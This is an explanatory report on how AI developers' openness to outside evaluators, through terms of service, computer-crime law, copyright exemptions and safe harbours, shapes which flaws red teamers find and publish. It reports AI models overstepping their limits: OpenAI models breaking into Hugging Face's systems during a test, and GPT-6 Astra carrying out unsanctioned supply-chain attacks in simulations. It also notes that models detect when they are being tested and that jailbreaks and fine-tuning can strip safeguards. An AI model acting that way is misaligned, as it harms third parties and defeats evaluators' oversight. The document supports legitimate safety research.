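# How AI developers' openness to outside testing affects what evaluators find

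## Outside evaluators and the three stances developers take

External evaluators of artificial intelligence are people who assess a system but do not work for the company that built it. They range from a doctoral student with a chatbot subscription to an organisation with dozens of staff, and some run no tests but check whether a developer's safety claims are sound. Developers test their own models too, usually earlier and with better tools. One reason to involve outsiders as well is conflict of interest. Companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) also doubted that in-house teams are large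 or varied enough to represent a product's users around the world.

Evaluators look for flaws, meaning any unsafe or unwanted behaviour of an AI system. This covers much more than the security holes that software companies have long dealt with. It includes giving instructions for making a weapon, or breaking into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's models did to the company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. In computer security, a red team has permission to play the attacker. Longpre and colleagues explain that AI researchers use the term more loosely, to include outsiders who may have no permission.

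### Who tests from outside

Many outside evaluators are academics, hobbyists and journalists who test a released product uninvited, with the same access as any customer. Longpre and colleagues list what uninvited researchers had found by early 2024. Some found that safeguards were weaker in languages with little training text. Others used the developer's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to remove a model's safety training in ways that were hard to detect.

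Bounty hunters also volunteer, but they may be paid. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one for security flaws in its systems. Public contests attract similar people. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 red-teaming competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The company uses attacks from the competitions to test new models and publishes the results for each named model. In November 2026, a single attempt to get past the safeguards on chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

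Contracted evaluators work by agreement with the developer, often on models that the public cannot yet use. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Others include Apollo Research, which concentrates on models that scheme or deceive, and Transluce, led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Contracted evaluators are not necessarily paid by developers. METR is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model time that they provide. Not all contracted evaluators test models. OpenAI sorts its outside collaborators into those who run independent evaluations, those who review the company's own methods, and subject experts who try the model on real tasks from their field.

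Governments have evaluators as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science ministry. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. An early staff member told Lawfare that the institute's mandate covered guidelines, research and testing models before release.

Some evaluators fit none of these descriptions. Amazon, for example, has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2026 Amazon took its own findings about Anthropic's Fable model to the company, evidently not treating US agencies' approval of the model as final. The agencies had tested and approved Fable days before its release, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times for *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

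### What hosting gives the developer

Someone who wants to find the holes in a web browser can install a copy and take it apart at home. Most leading AI models allow nothing of the kind. They are hosted: the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users send it text through a website or an API, the channel through which other programs reach it. (Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since anyone with enough computing power can run them.)

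Longpre and colleagues compare hosted models with earlier online services. A hosted model generally requires an account, unlike a search engine, so the developer can identify users and block them. Posts on a social network are often public, but a chatbot answers one user at a time, so outsiders cannot see what it tells other people.

The developer can also change the model without notice. A flaw that a researcher documents may disappear days later, and the researcher may not know whether the company fixed it or switched to another version. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing that infers a test-taker's underlying traits from the pattern of answers to particular questions. They fitted it to eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and showed that it can detect a change of model behind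 an API, though it can't restore access to the old model.

Most outsiders have black-box access, which means they see only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also shows the model's internals, such as the numerical scores it uses to pick each next word. Longpre and colleagues point out that a tester with black-box access often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model itself, from a separate filter that caught the question, or from the website cutting off the reply. If a filter caught the question, the model might still answer it for anyone who gets past the filter.

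Until recently, outside evaluators often got only a model's final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version saved at one point in training), shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as a case that such testing could not have caught, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Three stances

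A developer's stance is how it treats outside evaluators in practice, and its announcements are a poor guide to that. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the pledge.

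An **adversarial** developer deters outside evaluators. Its terms of service forbid their tests, it closes their accounts or threatens to sue, and it may leave their reports unanswered. The evaluators affected are often doing good-faith research, meaning tests designed to find and correct flaws while avoiding harm. Longpre and colleagues cite researchers who lost their accounts during such work, without warning or a chance to appeal.

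A **good-faith** developer tolerates outside evaluators and protects those who follow its rules. It publishes the rules, accepts reports, and takes no action against people who comply, ideally under an explicit promise (a safe harbour). It gives them no special help, so they have only the access any customer has. OpenAI's invitation to hackers acting in good faith is one example. A company would also take this stance by adopting the standard authorisation for AI testers that HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published in January. That authorisation covers unintended behaviours and outputs as well as ordinary security holes.

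A **cooperative** developer goes further and helps evaluators by providing unreleased models, internal documents, staff time or free computing. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

These stances describe a developer's relationship with a particular evaluator, so one company can take several at once. In 2024 leading developers ran access programmes for selected researchers while their terms of service prohibited independent work on most of the sensitive flaws. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances of selection, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. This is testimony from informal talks among themselves and colleagues, not a measurement. Still, it is enough to show that a company's openness to testing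 has to be judged separately for each evaluator and each kind of flaw.

### From stance to published finding

For the public to learn of a flaw through outside testing, three things have to happen in order. A capable person has to search for it. The search has to reveal it. And the finding has to come out. Write *s* for the probability that a capable person searches, *v* for the probability that the search reveals the flaw, given that it takes place, and *p* for the probability that the finding is published, given that there is one. Then

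probability that the flaw is found and published = *s* × *v* × *p*.

This is the chain rule of probability. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the steps don't have to be independent. Nobody has measured the three numbers for any real developer, but for illustration, let *s* = 0.5, *v* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.8. The product is 0.16, or about one flaw in six. If the developer promises not to sue or suspend researchers, and *s* rises to 0.8 as a result, the product becomes 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256. The public then learns of 60% more flaws, although the developer has shown nobody anything new.

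That calculation assumes that the newcomers search as well as the people who were searching before. If the people bold enough to search earlier were also more skilled, *v* falls a little as *s* rises, and the gain is smaller.

Because the factors are multiplied, improving the lowest one raises the result most. From the same starting point, a perfect *v* would raise the result to 0.4, a perfect *s* to 0.32, and a perfect *p* to only 0.2. A developer that improves a different factor can therefore look generous without changing the result much.

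An adversarial stance first affects *s*. Researchers who fear for their accounts delay a project or drop it. According to Longpre and colleagues, some choose a tamer one, such as testing a harmless text prompt instead of an offensive image. This last effect is easy to overlook because the total amount of research may stay the same while the worst flaws go unexamined.

The value of *v* depends on how much access and time evaluators have. Searches miss an existing flaw, giving a false negative, at a rate of 1 − *v*, or six in ten with the figures above. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks, and that several teams often shared a single connection with a cap on use. Better access would not eliminate false negatives, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it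 seems. The AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe.

The last factor, *p*, depends on what the searcher dares and is allowed to publish. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that the British institute had released results for five language models without naming them, and that outsiders could not corroborate the pre-release tests run by METR and Apollo Research. Practice has since changed, at least in Britain. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute named the model it had tested, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

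An unpublished finding can still do good if the evaluator tells the developer privately and the developer fixes the flaw. The product doesn't count those cases because it measures only what everyone else learns.

### Help and dependence

A friendlier stance may not raise all three factors together. Moving from adversarial to good-faith probably raises *s* and *p*, with no downside for the searcher. The effect of cooperation is harder to judge. It can raise *v* a great deal, since an evaluator with internal documents and early checkpoints can find things that no customer could. But the developer grants that access voluntarily and can end it. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He thought the short testing windows and limited connections followed from the same problem. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026),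 Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, similarly complained that the companies' efforts, though good, rest on goodwill alone.

Evaluators who are given access must also keep some information secret. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss unreleased models by codename.

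METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators saw a great deal of internal evidence and could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know that they cannot check much of the evidence behind the conclusions.

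Such a bargain can leave the chain's product unchanged. With the illustrative figures, if deep access doubles *v* to 0.8 but the developer's control over publication halves *p* to 0.4, the product is still 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16.

An evaluator that depends on a developer can still disagree with it publicly. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator intent on pleasing Anthropic would have left that out. Still, one public disagreement proves little about those that outsiders never hear of.

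*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than a hundred researchers and practitioners, asks companies to treat inside access for a few evaluators as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, never as a replacement. A simple example shows why. Suppose invited and uninvited evaluators form two groups that search independently, each with a 0.16 chance of finding and publishing a given flaw. The chance that at least one group does so is 1 − 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.29. If the company works well with the first group but shuts out the second, the chance falls to 0.16.

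## How terms of service and computer law discourage searching

A researcher who tests a chatbot without an invitation can break her contract with the developer by typing a single prompt. To open an account, she accepts terms of service that bind her to a usage policy, a list of things customers may not do with the model. Usage policies generally forbid trying to get the model to help write malware, for example, whatever the motive. But she can only learn whether the safeguards against this hold by trying to get past them.

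Automated filters may then flag the prompt. OpenAI has acknowledged using human reviewers and automated systems to catch misuse of GPT-4, and punishing it with warnings, suspensions and bans. If the company closes the account, the researcher can't finish the test and loses any other work that depended on the account. The company could then sue her, alleging that she breached her contract, gained unauthorised access to its computers, or broke a digital lock on copyrighted software.

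Account closures are much better documented than lawsuits. Several companies have closed researchers' accounts, but so far lawsuits over good-faith tests of AI models are mostly a fear among researchers. In 2024, supporters of such research asked for an exemption from US copyright law. A lawsuit or threatening letter would have helped their request, but they offered no concrete example, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

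### What the companies' terms allowed

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. Their comparison covers the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2 and is now out of date, but it shows how little protection uninvited testers had when this kind of testing began.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave some reason for blocking a user | Had an appeals process |
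|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None listed | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing, without a legal promise | No | No | No |

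Where legal protection existed, it mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a bug that lets one customer into another's account. It did not cover a researcher who got the same company's model to produce hate speech. Even for security work, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher would therefore learn whether she was protected only after she had done the work, and the decision would be made by the company whose product she had just made look bad.

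OpenAI improved its entry in late January 2024, when it extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper. This suggests that a company can change its terms quickly when it wants to. But the new wording left the limits unclear, and OpenAI did not reply when the researchers emailed to ask what its usage policy exempted.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by six of the same researchers, reported little improvement. No major developer offered comprehensive protection, although many had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Company policies still did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (write prompts that get a model past its safeguards), even to assess threats to US national security. The brief drew on the same review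 of seven companies, so it repeats the earlier finding at a later date but does not independently confirm it.

### Accounts that companies closed

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They understandably withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so nobody else can judge how careful the testers were or what the companies believed was happening.

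The case with the most public detail involves Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and concluded that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

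Midjourney also rewrote its terms so that users who tried to violate anyone's intellectual property risked legal action or a permanent ban. In another clause, the company warned those whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". There is no sign that Midjourney threatened Southen personally with legal action, and he completed the study despite the expense and nuisance of the bans. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of repeated suspensions at hundreds of dollars and mentioned blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses. The U.S. Copyright Office objected that they had cited nothing to support this.

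Account suspensions did limit what another team could learn. *Masterkey*, a study of automated jailbreaking, left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated failed attempts got the researchers' account automatically suspended, which ruled out long trials. They ran a small test instead and cut it short because of the same risk, so Ernie was examined less thoroughly than its competitors. The researchers did not mention any fear of being sued.

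### How researchers adapted

Most testers never lose an account, but they hear about those who do. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a kind of test, then go no further than those people did. A single suspension can therefore delay or shrink projects at institutions the company has never dealt with.

Fear also affects how researchers disclose what they find. Companies gave little guidance on whether to publish the prompts that worked, only the general method, or just the result. In response, some researchers told only a few close contacts or held back their most sensitive results for longer. Other teams then had trouble reproducing the work, and the public learned of the problem late. So restrictive terms lower *p*, the chance that a finding comes out, as well as *s*, the chance that somebody searches.

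The evidence for these effects, as for the drift to tamer topics and the favouritism towards well-connected applicants, comes from informal discussion among the paper's authors and their colleagues rather than a survey, and nobody counted the abandoned projects. The authors warn that their sample leaves out people who decided against safety research or were scared off by the legal uncertainty. They were also campaigning for legal protection at the time, with an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates.

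However, the U.S. Copyright Office listed several published studies that attacked ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard without any apparent trouble. These studies show that plenty of people went ahead, but they can't show how many didn't, because abandoned projects don't produce papers. Most plausibly, fear of the companies reduced the research somewhat and redirected a good deal of it.

Longpre and colleagues observed that most outside red teaming concentrated on two families of models. One was Meta's Llama, which researchers could download and attack on their own machines, without an account that Meta could close. The other was OpenAI's, which was popular and often had lax enforcement. A company that enforced its rules strictly would have attracted fewer testers, so its model would have had fewer published flaws and could have looked safer than a rival's for that reason alone.

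### When breaking the terms becomes hacking

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation, or who go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue, though it usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Whether an AI researcher is at legal risk depends largely on whether breaching the terms of service makes her access unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, a use his department forbade. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. By that reasoning, a paying customer who logs in and types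 a forbidden prompt still has authorised access. But the court left undecided whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised or whether a contract can do so too.

Lower courts had already given researchers some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test them for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking the websites' terms would not by itself be a crime under the CFAA. But a researcher's legal position is probably weaker once a company has told them to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court agreed that breaching terms is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA, but it found against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter ordering it to stop. A suspended researcher who opens a second account is closer to that situation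 than one who was never warned, although an automated suspension notice differs from a lawyer's letter.

Longpre and colleagues thought that a developer could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) against researchers who made its model behave in unintended ways, but they noted that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated. Sending a model a message through the interface provided for messages is hard to describe as breaking into a computer.

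In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy removes some of the fear, but it guides only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still apply their own computer-crime laws. It also defines the research it protects as the testing, investigation or correction of "a security flaw or vulnerability". Getting a model to reveal other customers' data clearly fits that definition, but a prosecutor could reasonably say that showing a model marks down job applicants with foreign names does not, even though that flaw may matter just as much.

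The department seems sympathetic to the wider kind of testing. In April 2024 its computer-crime section wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy, but the letter does not promise that researchers won't be prosecuted. Some tests are also illegal whatever a company permits. In certain jurisdictions, knowingly asking an image generator for some kinds of content is a crime, even for a red teamer.

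The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims in the case, arguing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a sign that the legal danger is real. It is a weak sign, because OpenAI was defending itself and did not sue the newspaper for hacking, and the Times was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, not reporting a safety flaw. The argument might still worry researchers because the Times used an ordinary method. Like red teamers, it wrote prompts until the model produced something it shouldn't.

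Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates a similar problem, because it makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no defence for good-faith research. Security companies have campaigned for one for years, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. A statutory defence would be stronger than the American prosecution policy, because a defendant could rely on it in court, whereas the department can withdraw its policy. But if Parliament words the defence around security vulnerabilities, people who test AI models for bias or dangerous advice will face the same uncertainty as in the United States.

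### The failed request for a copyright exemption

The other American law that worried researchers is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can affect people who don't intend to copy anything. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and security researchers won one in 2015. People who test AI also look for discrimination, inaccuracy and harmful output, and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that it was unclear whether the exemption covered testing for those problems.

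The security exemption applies only to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or systems whose operator has agreed to the test, so it does not cover a person who tests a hosted model against the developer's wishes.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the industry group Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported him and asked that the exemption also cover other harmful outputs. The opponents were a trade association of app makers, the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They argued that the request was too broad and that the real obstacle was the AI companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to set aside.

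The Office largely agreed with the second argument. In October 2024 it refused the exemption, although it considered the research valuable and probably non-infringing. It took the barriers that researchers had described and asked whether getting around each one would count as breaking a lock:

- **Accounts.** A password is a genuine lock, and breaking into somebody's account could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban, or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts that had considered the matter held that a person who enters a valid password has not circumvented anything, even if she had no permission to use it.
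- **Rate limits.** These cap how many prompts a user may send in a given time. They do not ask the user for a key, only for patience. One technique for dealing with them is to wait longer after each error message, which OpenAI's own documentation recommends.
- **Safeguards.** A developer may filter what goes in and out of a model, add hidden instructions to each prompt, or train the model to refuse. None of these keeps people out, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. As far as the Office could tell, the system processes a jailbreak prompt just like any other.

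The Office concluded that the companies' control of their own platforms, through contracts and closed accounts, was holding the research back. An exemption from section 1201 would not have changed that control. It might even have done harm by implying that similar tests without an exemption were illegal, when they probably weren't. Suzy Wilson, a senior official at the Office, told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the research: "it simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

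The refusal was therefore better for researchers than it sounded. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning good news because the Office had put in writing that common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. But the Office added that it did not approve of the conduct, it based its view on what it called a thin record, and a court could disagree.

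The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, had already supported the request. NTIA (2024) complained that software vendors had used access controls to resist research that might expose flaws in their products. It accepted most of the Office's reasoning about accounts and rate limits, but thought that a prompt could bypass an access control in at least one case, when a researcher tricks a model into revealing hidden instructions that its developer trained it to keep secret. It also gave more weight than the Office did to academics who said that section 1201 deterred them. The Office found their statements too vague, since none named a project dropped because of the law.

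NTIA also pointed out that a breach of contract may carry a much lighter penalty than a DMCA violation, so a researcher willing to risk the first might still fear the second. The Office treated the terms of service as the true obstacle, which suggests that section 1201 made little difference, but removing one legal risk can change a researcher's decision even if others remain.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) begins the next round and sets a deadline of December 7, 2026 for the first comments on ten proposed classes of exemption. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the protection for security research should last until 2030. An investor newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), lists new proposals on topics such as captions,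 smart televisions and video games. It does not mention one for AI research, but it does not name all ten.

### Can a developer tell a researcher from an attacker?

Developers have a serious reason for rules that also restrict researchers. A filter checks only the text of a prompt, and a red teamer's request for malware may be identical to a criminal's. Anyone can claim to be doing research. The researchers who want the rules changed concede that the hard part of their proposal is distinguishing researchers from criminals without greatly burdening the developer.

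When real researchers are rare among flagged accounts, even a good check for identifying them lets through a lot of impostors. In a hypothetical example, a company's filters flag 1,000 accounts for asking how to make a nerve agent, and ten of them belong to real researchers. The company spares anyone who can show a university affiliation, which nine of the ten researchers can do, but so can 1% of everyone else. The company therefore spares nine researchers and about ten other people, so more than half of the accounts it trusts belong to people it shouldn't trust.

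How much this matters depends on what the prompts are about. The developers' argument is strong for requests about nerve agents, where even ten strangers with free access may be too many. It is weak for requests that make an image generator imitate a film still, which would do little harm. Usage policies covered both kinds of request. One jailbreaking study that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed took its thirteen forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, and these included malware and fraud but also legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying.

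Closing an account doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. Southen was back on Midjourney with a new account soon enough to finish his study, and a criminal with a stolen credit card could presumably do the same. An academic has more to lose, because the same account may support years of other work and because she publishes under her own name. According to the paper's own summary, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, the rules discourage honest people from investigating weaknesses that dishonest people go on exploiting. Bans still have some use because they slow down careless and casual users, who may be most of the people who misuse a chatbot.

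Another objection, raised by the U.S. Copyright Office, is that heavy testing on other people's servers could increase developers' costs and make it harder for them to offer free or cheap services. A rate limit deals with that problem directly and applies to everyone, regardless of motive.

None of these reasons justifies refusing to hear an appeal. An automated filter has to act within seconds and will misjudge some people, but an employee reviewing the case a week later can look up the researcher, read her earlier papers and call her university. For four of the seven developers in the 2024 comparison, Longpre and colleagues found no evidence of any process for suspended researchers to request such a review.

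## Safe harbours for researchers who search in good faith

A safe harbour is a company's advance promise not to punish researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow stated rules. People who look for ordinary software bugs have had such promises for years. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers extend them to research into any flaw, including output that the usage policy forbids. An open letter with more than 350 signatures supported the proposal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) repeated the letter's main complaint that security researchers could rely on companies' promises, clear norms for reporting flaws and a Justice Department policy, while people who studied AI safety had few such protections.

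The proposal combined a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits, with a technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised never to sue can still close an account halfway through a test. The known reprisals against AI researchers have mostly been account closures, so the technical promise would probably help most of them more. It is also harder to keep, because the developer has to tell researchers from attackers while they are still using the system.

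### What each clause does

Longpre and colleagues drafted model wording for companies to adopt. It starts with a declaration that the company considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. Permission to use a computer normally comes from its owner, so a company that had published this statement would find it hard to call the same research hacking. One small defect is that the clause authorises "security research", although the proposal is meant to cover unwanted behaviour of every kind. A company that copied the clause should change the phrase.

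The company also promises not to bring or threaten legal action, including copyright claims for bypassing digital locks. The promise not to threaten is useful because a researcher without a lawyer may well drop a project after receiving a stern letter.

The company next waives the usage policy terms that conflict with the safe harbour, but only for research the safe harbour covers. The policy still forbids most of what a red teamer does, so without the waiver a researcher would breach her contract by doing work the safe harbour allows.

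Someone other than the company might sue the researcher, such as a film studio whose characters she got an image generator to copy. The company can't prevent that and promises only to "take steps to make known" that she acted in good faith. This statement would be useful in court, but the company doesn't promise her a lawyer or money. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers more in its bug bounty. Before it passes details of a report to an affected third party, it gets that party to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. It also shares her name only with her written permission.

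The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers. It also promises to provide an appeals process, to restore any account it closed by mistake, and not to limit research because the results may be against its interests.

In return, the researcher tests only the systems the company has listed and promptly reports what she finds. She keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She must not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, she has to stop, report it at once and delete her copies.

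Protection depends on how a researcher behaves rather than who she is, so hobbyists and professors can both qualify. Somebody has to judge that behaviour, and for Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company should not have sole discretion to do so.

### Two ways to protect an account

Trusted institutions could help keep researchers' accounts open by vouching for the researchers in advance. A university, public body or nonprofit would choose which researchers to admit and give them access through its own API keys. The developer could trace any misuse to that institution, which would be responsible for it. Longpre and colleagues suggested a trial through the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that already shared developers' computing credits with researchers. They also cited a precedent in which the University of Michigan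 acted as the intermediary for outside research on Meta's social media data.

Under this arrangement, the company would no longer choose individual researchers, but it would still choose the institutions, so it could pick a few friendly ones and leave out its critics. People without an institution would also have trouble getting access. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, had no obvious university to vouch for him.

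The alternative is to let people appeal after a suspension. The developer would publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, ideally with an independent body checking the decisions. Outsiders could then see a pattern of unfair refusals and complain about it. Appeals are open to everyone, and the developer gives up less control. However, a researcher can appeal only after she has lost her account, and a long wait may ruin a study of a model that is about to be replaced.

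### HackerOne's framework

Klyman and colleagues reported in June 2024 that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. HackerOne tried a voluntary approach instead. In January 2026 it published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. HackerOne cites the 2024 proposal among the recommendations it follows.

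HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor of 2022 already covered security research on websites, software and infrastructure. HackerOne says the AI version also covers tests of a model's behaviour, including tests for unintended outputs and ways round its safeguards. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the limits of the Justice Department's policy made it important for companies to act themselves (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

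Organisations that adopt the AI version agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, to refrain from legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers whom third parties pursue. In its guidance, HackerOne advises organisations not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to remove protection retroactively after a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. This is better than letting a company judge its own critics, but it gives no independent party the power to settle the dispute.

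The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, as HackerOne stated at the launch. A bank that builds its customer chatbot on another company's model can authorise tests of the chatbot, but presumably can't waive the model developer's terms. Adopting the framework also doesn't change which systems a programme lists, so a company could display the badge without opening its main model to testers. The exemption from terms of service might remove the grounds for closing an account, but the framework is mainly a legal safe harbour, and neither the announcement nor the guidance contains a promise to keep accounts open.

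HackerOne switches on the security version by default for new programmes, but customers have to select the AI version, which only HackerOne's staff can then switch off. The launch announcement named well-known customers, including Anthropic, but no organisation that had adopted the new framework. In a May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty programme, the fields for both safe harbours are empty. Anthropic may have adopted neither, or the fields may not have been filled in.

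### What the large developers offer

Anthropic's own promise covers security research. Under its May 2026 bounty policy, the company will not take legal action against anyone who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic had the same discretion in 2024, and softens it by saying it will generally presume good faith in people who comply. But the policy does not waive conflicting terms, protect accounts or offer help if a third party sues.

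Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model are outside the bounty's scope. Anthropic asks people to report them by email, but its promise not to sue does not clearly cover people who do. It does pay for one kind of safety research through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted applicants get free access to a model and up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must draw out detailed information related to biological threats. The programme encourages people to search but lets Anthropic control whether the public learns what they find. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

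OpenAI invites outsiders to report security flaws, but it prefers to have safety work done by people it has chosen, apart from the academic safety research it agreed to protect in January 2024. CyberScoop described a network of vetted red teamers whom OpenAI commissions for particular tasks, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

The evidence for Google and Meta is older. The 2024 comparison did not include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so it can't be used to rank xAI against the others.

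| Developer | Security research | Research into model behaviour | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promise not to sue, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | No clear promise; separate programme for selected testers of biological safeguards | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Legal safe harbour | Legal safe harbour for academic safety research, with unclear limits | 2024; renewed invitation to security researchers in 2026 |
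| Google | Bug bounty, but no safe harbour listed | None listed | 2024 |
| Meta | Safe harbour, with Meta as sole judge of good faith | None | 2024 |

Anthropic's 2026 policy suggests that the gap between security and safety research found in the 2024 comparison still exists. A company can generously reward someone for finding a security flaw in its website while promising nothing to someone who shows that its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

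### One test under three policies

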